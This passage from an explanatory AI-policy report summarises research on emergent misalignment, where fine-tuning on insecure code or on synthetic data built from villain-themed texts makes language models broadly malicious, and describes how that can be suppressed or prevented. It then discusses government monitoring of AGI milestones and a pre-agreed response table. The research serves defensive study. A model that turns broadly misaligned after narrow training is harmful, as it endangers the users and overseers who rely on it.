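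Later research has somewhat narrowed down when the danger arises. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four open models to documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did. The damage can also be hard to measure because it varies from one test question to another, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined the effects of insecure code in four models, including the more recent Qwen3.5.

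Good behaviour can transfer as well. When Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on harmless examples, about 200 examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Examples unrelated to alignment could also work. However, they measured success with 44 prompts and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned, so subtler problems could have remained.

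Developers may also be able to prevent the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that when the relevant pattern was removed from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the problem. It also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made misalignment worse, so a developer who broadens a model by adding many small datasets can't assume that a few bad examples in each will be harmless. After any specialised training, it makes sense to test the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

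### Choosing the response before the milestone

The National Science and Technology Council made three recommendations about monitoring. In Recommendation 10, it asked its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to follow progress, report regularly to senior officials and update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced. The subcommittee included representatives of departments and agencies from Defense to Social Security. The Council also asked the government to watch for milestones in other countries (Recommendation 11) and asked companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they might reach soon (Recommendation 12). It did not specify a response to any milestone.

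Many organisations do parts of this work in 2026. Much of the public evidence comes from private groups, such as METR on time horizons, ARC Prize on unfamiliar games and the Forecasting Research Institute on expert opinion. Government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Defense Department to create a steering committee on the future of AI, whose remit includes AGI. A committee for one department can't replace a public list of milestones for the whole government. Outside groups also still depend on companies for early information about unreleased systems.

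An official can fill the gap in the Council's recommendations by agreeing on a response before anyone reaches the milestone. Her plan might include these entries:

| Milestone | Response |
|---|---|
| A robot passes the housecleaning test | Allow unsupervised use in a few hundred homes, require incident reports, and expand only if serious accidents stay below a stated rate. |
| One model replaces specialist systems in several essential services | Test the services for shared failures and keep a backup that does not use the same model. |
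| An agent learns a job by changing its own weights | Treat earlier safety tests as out of date, limit the number of copies, and retest them on a fixed schedule. |

A milestone can justify a precaution without proving that AGI is near. A $2 million precaution that would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 4%. This calculation works best for familiar losses with known costs. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of applying such probabilities to catastrophic risks and warn that protection against one danger can make another worse. For example, keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They consider greater transparency useful under either view of AI, so the official will probably get agreement more easily on incident reports than on restrictions.

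She should also name who has the authority to act and what evidence would justify ending each precaution. Without a named decision-maker, a company could delay the response by disputing the result on the day its system passes. Unless she states in the plan what evidence would justify lifting a restriction, officials could keep it in place long after the risk had gone.
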